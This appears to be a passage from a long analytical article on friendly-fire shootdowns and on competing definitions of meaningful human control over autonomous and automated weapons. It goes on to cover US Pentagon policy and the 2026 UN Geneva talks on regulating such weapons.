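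If that is correct, the shooter in this case may have been able to fly closer and look, which a ship's crew cannot do with a contact 20 miles away in the dark. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, identify the aircraft by eye. It was about seven in the morning, and he thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. Because the crews survived, he inferred that the missiles were probably small, heat-seeking ones fired from behind, which would have put the Kuwaiti pilot fairly close.

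Kuwaiti forces had reason to be tense, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on or what the Kuwaiti pilot saw on his displays. Central Command does not appear to have published final findings. *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft*, an Associated Press report from December 2026, still attributed the losses simply to Kuwaiti air defences. The case may therefore be an example of a person making this mistake with little help from automation, but nobody outside the investigation can yet say which countermeasure failed.

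That report concerned a newer loss. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The Pentagon has decided to use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". Iran had been launching drones and missiles in the area. *CENTCOM подтвердило, что американский F-16 был сбит* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, says The New York Times had reported that another American fighter might have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian missile. That would be the same mistake the Gettysburg's crew made, but these findings are preliminary.

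### The shots nobody fired

All these cases came to light because somebody fired. When an operator correctly refuses to fire, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry, so a list of shootdowns makes human judgement look worse than it is.

Some refusals to fire do become known because they happened close to a disaster. In 1988 the frigate USS Sides, which was near the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged it not to be a threat. His crew was not in the middle of a gun battle, which probably helped. The Patriot crew that checked the flight data in 2003 also held its fire. The Gettysburg's crew did not fire at the third jet, but the published accounts do not explain why. The crew may have used good judgement, or the confusion may have ended.

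Counting only the shootdowns that occurred can give a very misleading picture of how many human judgement prevents. Suppose that over some years a navy's computers and sensors wrongly mark 200 friendly aircraft as hostile, and crews reject 196 of these labels and shoot down the other four aircraft. Human judgement has prevented 98 per cent of the possible shootdowns, but investigators will find a human decision behind each one that occurred. If there were only five false labels and crews rejected one, they would have prevented just 20 per cent, but the public record would still show four shootdowns, each approved by a person.

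The number of aircraft destroyed leaves out right decisions not to fire, and it also leaves out wrong decisions to fire when the missiles happen to miss. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, but a fault in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching it, Business Insider reports. The second jet over the Red Sea would have counted as a loss if the missile had flown slightly differently.

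Armed forces could measure how often crews prevent mistaken shootdowns better than outsiders can. Aegis ships record what their sensors and operators do, which is how investigators learned that Iran Air 655 was climbing. A navy could search these recordings for every friendly or civilian aircraft that the system or a sailor marked as hostile, and determine how often the crew caught the error, how long it took and what evidence changed their minds. It would also have to count missed threats. The crew of USS Stark tracked the Iraqi jet that attacked their ship in 1987 but never fired at it, and a navy that made its crews slower to shoot would have to accept more cases like that.

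## What would make human control of a weapon meaningful?

The captain of USS Gettysburg himself decided to fire, but he had so little correct information that one can question how much control he had. Diplomats and campaigners call the standard that such decisions should meet "meaningful human control". Roughly, people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be really theirs. Governments and researchers disagree about how much is enough, and about whether international law should require it.

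*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to an April 2013 paper on British policy by Article 36, a campaign group. The group takes its name from the article of a 1977 treaty that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The group wanted the law to require such control over every individual attack.

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it let diplomats put off an argument about definitions. Under the American definition, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that this covers Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets; a version of the Harpy drone that can circle for nine hours looking for radars to destroy; and arguably even landmines.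 The British defence ministry's definition required a weapon to understand "higher level intent", which no existing weapon could do. It is easier to ask what people must do than what makes a machine autonomous, and governments that disagree can still use the phrase because it is vague.

### Four accounts of control

In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes start with two arrangements that most people would reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts him to, without understanding what is happening. They conclude that meaningful control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the intended result. Someone must also be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable.

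Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed a less demanding standard in a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Under it, operators must make informed, conscious decisions, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The armed force must test the weapon and train its operators so that they can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre did not want to hold new weapons to a higher standard than older weapons that were already accepted. Nobody can call back a bomb once it is dropped, or many missiles once they are launched. Such a missile could meet their standard if the person who launched it knew what it would hit, but it would fail a strict requirement for timely intervention.

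In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires anyone to approve each shot. The first, tracking, is that the system, including its operators, responds to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it. If those people would hold fire because a bus has stopped beside the target, the system must hold fire too. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

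Amoroso and Tamburrini give people three jobs. A person must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, somebody must be answerable for the attack, and a human being, not a machine, must make the moral decision to take a life. They grade control on a scale based on one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
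2. A computer suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A computer selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A computer selects and attacks the target, but a person can stop it.
5. A computer selects and attacks the target with nobody involved after activation.

They want the levels with more human control to apply by default. A weapon could operate with less control only if states had agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use.

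### One harbour, two ways to defend it

The same weapons can rank in opposite orders under these accounts. Suppose a battery protects a harbour from rockets that fly at 1,000 metres a second. Its radar detects them 40 kilometres away, so they arrive 40 seconds later. An interceptor must launch at least 25 seconds before impact, so the crew has at most 15 seconds to decide.

In the automatic arrangement, the commander closes the airspace to the west for two hours and lets the battery fire by itself at anything coming from that direction faster than any friendly aircraft can fly. She knows how the software classifies objects and has checked that the radar is working. An operator can stop the battery but will rarely have time to judge an individual rocket.

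In the approval arrangement, the battery covers every direction and the airspace stays open. The software's criteria for a rocket are so broad that a descending jet can meet them. The battery fires only after the operator presses a button, but he sees a rocket symbol on his screen and nobody has told him that the software can mislabel a jet.

On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the approval arrangement is at level 3 and the automatic one at level 4, so approval gives people more control. The automatic arrangement does better on tracking and tracing, because it responds to the facts that matter and a commander who understood them set it up. The approval arrangement may destroy a jet that everyone involved would want to spare, and the person who presses the button has no way of knowing this.

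Amoroso and Tamburrini reply persuasively that an operator who can't recognise a mistake can't stop one, so level 3 is not enough on its own. They also find Iron Dome and similar defences against rockets less troubling than weapons like the Harpy, so they might accept an exception in a case like the harbour. But they would want states to agree to that exception in advance, whereas under tracking and tracing the answer would depend on the facts of the case.

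A commander can get those facts wrong, or claim the airspace is empty when it isn't. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a weapon needs a person's approval. They would have to inspect the software, the orders and the crew's training to find out whether the weapon tracks the right reasons. A graded scale is therefore easier to enforce, even though it can favour the worse arrangement.

### What air defence has made normal

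Most of this debate concerns future weapons, but Bode and Watts studied ones already in service. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems, then examined the operators' role in the Patriot shootdowns and the losses of Iran Air 655, Ukraine International 752 and Malaysia Airlines 17. A Buk missile hit the Malaysia Airlines flight over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people.

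Bode and Watts argue that control has become "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, operators often cannot deliberate because the system is too fast, complex and demanding. Over the decades, armed forces have also handed more and more tasks to the machine, so "human control" has come to refer to less and less. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and diplomats have mostly assumed that these systems pose no problem. Bode and Watts think this has created an unspoken norm that passively supervising a weapon is an acceptable degree of control. A treaty requiring meaningful human control might change little, because states could say that their crews already have it.

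Work outside their study gives this some support. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that nobody in international talks has challenged the autonomy of defences such as Iron Dome. Hawley's complaint about the "warm body" at the Patriot console is consistent with it too.

The evidence that automation caused the decline is weaker. A catalogue of functions shows what the machines can do, but not how crews ordinarily use them, and Bode and Watts picked their detailed cases because something had gone wrong. The shootdowns of Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752 fit the argument badly, because the weapon crews' mistakes did not come from deferring to a machine. It is also hard to say how much control has declined without knowing how well earlier crews with less automation told friend from enemy.

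Bode and Watts argue that for human control to be meaningful, an operator needs to understand the situation and how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. The operator also needs to be able to question the machine's decisions instead of trusting it too much, and should be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts want international law to forbid weapons that make these conditions impossible to meet. They consider good training necessary but not sufficient.

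These conditions are more useful than a rule that somebody must press a button, because an inspector could test them. The inspector could ask a crew when their system misclassifies aircraft, or show them a false track and see whether they notice. But Bode and Watts apply the conditions to specific targeting decisions, and if six rockets approach the harbour together, the operator has two and a half seconds for each. Applied strictly, the conditions would rule out a defence that most people would want to keep.

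### How much damage before someone can stop it

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons, proposed another way to compare weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He asks how much damage a weapon could do between the start of a failure and the moment when a person regains control. As a rough calculation,

mistaken attacks = number of weapons × attacks per minute × minutes until someone stops them

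Suppose a faulty launcher fires at a wrong target every ten seconds and its crew needs a minute to stop it. It will make six mistaken attacks. If 50 launchers run the same software, receive the same false data and take just as long to stop, they will make 300 mistaken attacks in total.

Scharre worries most that copies of a program tend to fail in the same way at the same time, while people are more likely to make different mistakes. An enemy who discovers a flaw could also trigger it. He compares the danger to that of automated share trading. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong.

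People can make the same mistake too, especially if they have had the same training or see the same false track, as Patriot crews did in 2003. A human decision before each attack therefore reduces the danger less than it would if every crew judged independently. But it also slows the attacks, which gives somebody else time to intervene.

The calculation also suggests limits that work without anyone approving each shot. A commander can load fewer missiles, switch the weapon on for only ten minutes, or confine it to a small area. A drone whose radio link is jammed cannot receive an order to stop, so only the limits people set before launch can restrict its damage. That damage is small for a drone with one warhead but may be very large for a swarm.

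### The person who takes the blame

A weapon may have an operator even when nobody can control it in time. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. She compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the system and the organisations behind it.

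The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown has some of these features. So does Iran's treatment of the soldiers who shot down flight 752, if Canada's criticism is right.

Elish's use of Air France flight 447 as an example is more debatable, because the co-pilots had control of the aircraft in the ordinary sense. Her argument works better for the gaps in their training. A fair judgment of such a case has to consider what the person could have done with the knowledge and time available, and who decided how much of each they would have.

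A law that requires only human approval could create more moral crumple zones. There would always be somebody to blame, even if that person could not have prevented the attack. The tracing condition avoids this, because an operator who doesn't understand the system cannot satisfy it. Investigators would have to look further up the chain of command, or at the designers.

Operators would not necessarily take less care if the blame went elsewhere. In an experiment, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable, but these pilots did not monitor the automation significantly better. An operator who ignored clear evidence would still deserve blame under any of the four accounts.

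### Software that proposes targets

In air defence, a person may have only seconds to decide because a missile is on its way. Armies also use AI to propose targets for planned strikes, where nothing forces anyone to hurry.

The best-known claims about review times come from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli magazine +972. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

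The Israeli army disputes this. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The army acknowledges using another system, Habsora (the Gospel), to help produce targets. The officers' accounts are serious evidence, but the army has not published records of how long reviewers took or how many proposals they rejected, so outsiders can't establish what was typical.

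If the officers are right, the review could have caught few errors. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 names, 100 of them are wrong, and three of those 100 are women. A reviewer who checks only the person's sex catches three mistakes and approves the other 97. This reviewer meets none of Bode and Watts's three conditions, even though a person has approved every attack.

But a short review isn't always a bad one. An analyst might recognise a tank in an open field in 20 seconds, though it takes much longer to establish who lives in a particular house and what he does. A final approval may also be short because it follows days of work by other people. A better test than timing the reviews would be to slip known mistakes into the proposals and count how many the reviewers reject.

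The officers also said that commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, which the army disputes too. If commanders did allow this, it was a human decision that a more careful review of each name would not have changed, so even a great deal of human control over a weapon does not ensure that people use it well.

American forces also want to make such decisions quickly. Emelia Probasco reported in a 2024 study for Georgetown University that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour using software from a programme called Maven. About 20 people could do work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The hourly rate was a goal, and these figures do not measure how long anyone actually spent on a strike.

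In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The new version describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current systems, so the reply does not contradict the doctrine's account of future ones.

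### Objections to requiring approval

Some researchers doubt that human approval makes attacks more lawful or more accurate. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that soldiers have a poor record of obeying the laws of war, and that machines could do better because they feel no fear or anger and can hold fire for longer. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that Arkin saw "daunting problems" to solve first, such as building machines that can tell civilians from fighters better than people can. The Vincennes shootdown supports part of Arkin's case, since a frightened crew misread correct data.

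Human approval can add errors as well as remove them, and its value depends on both. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are mistakes. Reviewers catch ten of the mistakes but also reject 30 correct proposals. If the targets are missiles flying towards a city, the battery spares ten aircraft or other harmless objects but lets 30 missiles through. If the targets are buildings in a planned bombing campaign, the reviewers spare ten wrong buildings, and analysts can look at the other 30 again the next day. A single rule for both cases would be a mistake, because the same reviewers may do much more good than harm in the bombing campaign but be harmful overall in missile defence.

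The case for automatic weapons is strongest in missile defence, where there may be no time for a person to approve firing. But that argument applies only to weapons facing such an attack. It does not justify letting a drone search a town for people to kill, because the attacker can choose when to strike.

Another objection is that people can exercise control earlier, when they design the weapon, choose the types of target and decide where and when to use it. Armed forces already rely on this earlier control for any missile they cannot recall. Bode and Watts accept that these stages matter, but consider the moment of use decisive.

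Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade launching a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the question is whether the drones should search for them one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The commander approved an attack on particular tanks in a particular place, and knows little about who else is inside that circle.

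Early control is therefore more convincing if the situation cannot change much before the attack. The harbour commander could decide in advance because she had closed the airspace and set a time limit, but the brigade's decision was out of date before the drones arrived.

### The American rules

The US Department of Defense regulates its weapons through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive divides weapons into three groups. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but a person can intervene. An autonomous weapon needs no further human action after activation.

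Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and developers must show that a weapon works reliably in realistic conditions. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most of them. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that these senior officials make the final decision. Human-supervised weapons are exempt from the review if they defend staffed bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption reflects how little time crews have to act in missile defence.

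The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that American diplomats defended this in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the situation. The missile and bombing examples suggest they had a point. But without a minimum, it is hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon falls short.

The Pentagon's categories depend on policy as well as engineering. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone by the American company Anduril that can reportedly find, track and attack targets by itself. In use, an operator makes the final decision, so the Pentagon would treat it as semi-autonomous. A commander could make it autonomous by changing an order.

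The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* may not cover software that proposes targets, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense if the software in practice decides whom to attack, because a rule that covers only the missile would then miss the most important decision.

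President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. No updated version appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The memorandum calls for AI systems that people can control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition even if its crew stopped it only after the first wrong attack. The memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces rely on. In February the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

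Some senators want to turn part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the annual defence bill, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The draft would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it does not define human judgment. A more specific bill, published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), would require that operators be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

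It is also uncertain how closely the Pentagon follows its existing guidance. Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including ones that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. But the office that teaches staff about these principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

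### The Red Cross and the experts' text

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough. In August 2026 it also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and a rule limiting the rest to targets that are military objects by nature (ICRC, 2026). A tank is military by nature, while a house becomes a military target only if soldiers use it, which is much harder for a machine to judge.

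This would allow a battery to shoot down rockets automatically, but it would do less to prevent mistaken identity. In 2003, the Patriot computers wrongly labelled their targets as missiles, which are military by nature.

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the text calls for control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and includes measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability, according to the United Nations meeting record *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

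The experts define an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers mainly intended it for. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it picks individual ones, but not if people have themselves identified the group, such as a particular formation. On this reading, the Altius might count as autonomous even when an operator approves each attack, although the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous.

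Russia, the United States and some other states had parts of the draft removed in the last days before it was finalised. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final version leaves out references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August, the ICRC had singled out predictability and traceability as important. The chair says that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, and that it covers measures at various stages of the weapon's life. The cuts matter most for the argument that people can exercise control early, because early control depends on the weapon being predictable.

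The experts also narrowed the draft's reference to international law in general to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Humanitarian law mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded. An army that shoots down its own aircraft by mistake does not generally break it, so the text would hardly apply to the Patriot and Gettysburg cases even if it became binding.

States already interpret the agreed words differently. Turkey declared that "control" and "judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying the two terms.

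### Two more years in Geneva

The parties to the convention began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

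The talks ended on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but not to negotiate a binding treaty. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that the experts will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, which may still be a binding protocol.

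About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Supporting negotiations does not commit a state to a binding result, so the two numbers measure different things.

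Many governments hold positions between the two camps. The table shows what some of them told the other parties in September, before the conference.

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol now, based on the experts' text |
| South Africa | Negotiate, but only within the convention |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps with non-binding parts |
| France | Negotiations are acceptable, but so is a compromise |
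| United Kingdom | A new mandate that preserves the consensus |
| China | A further mandate that every party accepts |
| India | More discussion, and no stigma on new technology |
| United States | Several more years of legal and technical work, with voluntary exchanges of practice |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of control |
| Turkey | The text should not lead to a binding instrument |

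Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and that they may even help armed forces comply with it. The law does apply, and it forbids indiscriminate attacks whoever or whatever carries them out. But it does not specify what an operator must know about the software or how long a review must take. If each state chooses its own form of control, a state could decide that a 20-second review is enough.

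Supporters of a treaty worry that armed forces will get used to these weapons before any rules exist, a process Bode and Watts describe in air defence. The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity. A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" because a binding agreement remains possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted such an agreement by the end of 2026.

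States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has suggested the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the convention, after talks within it had produced weaker rules, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. South Africa opposes moving the talks because it wants the major military powers to take part. But if the talks stay in the convention, those powers can block a binding protocol again in 2028.
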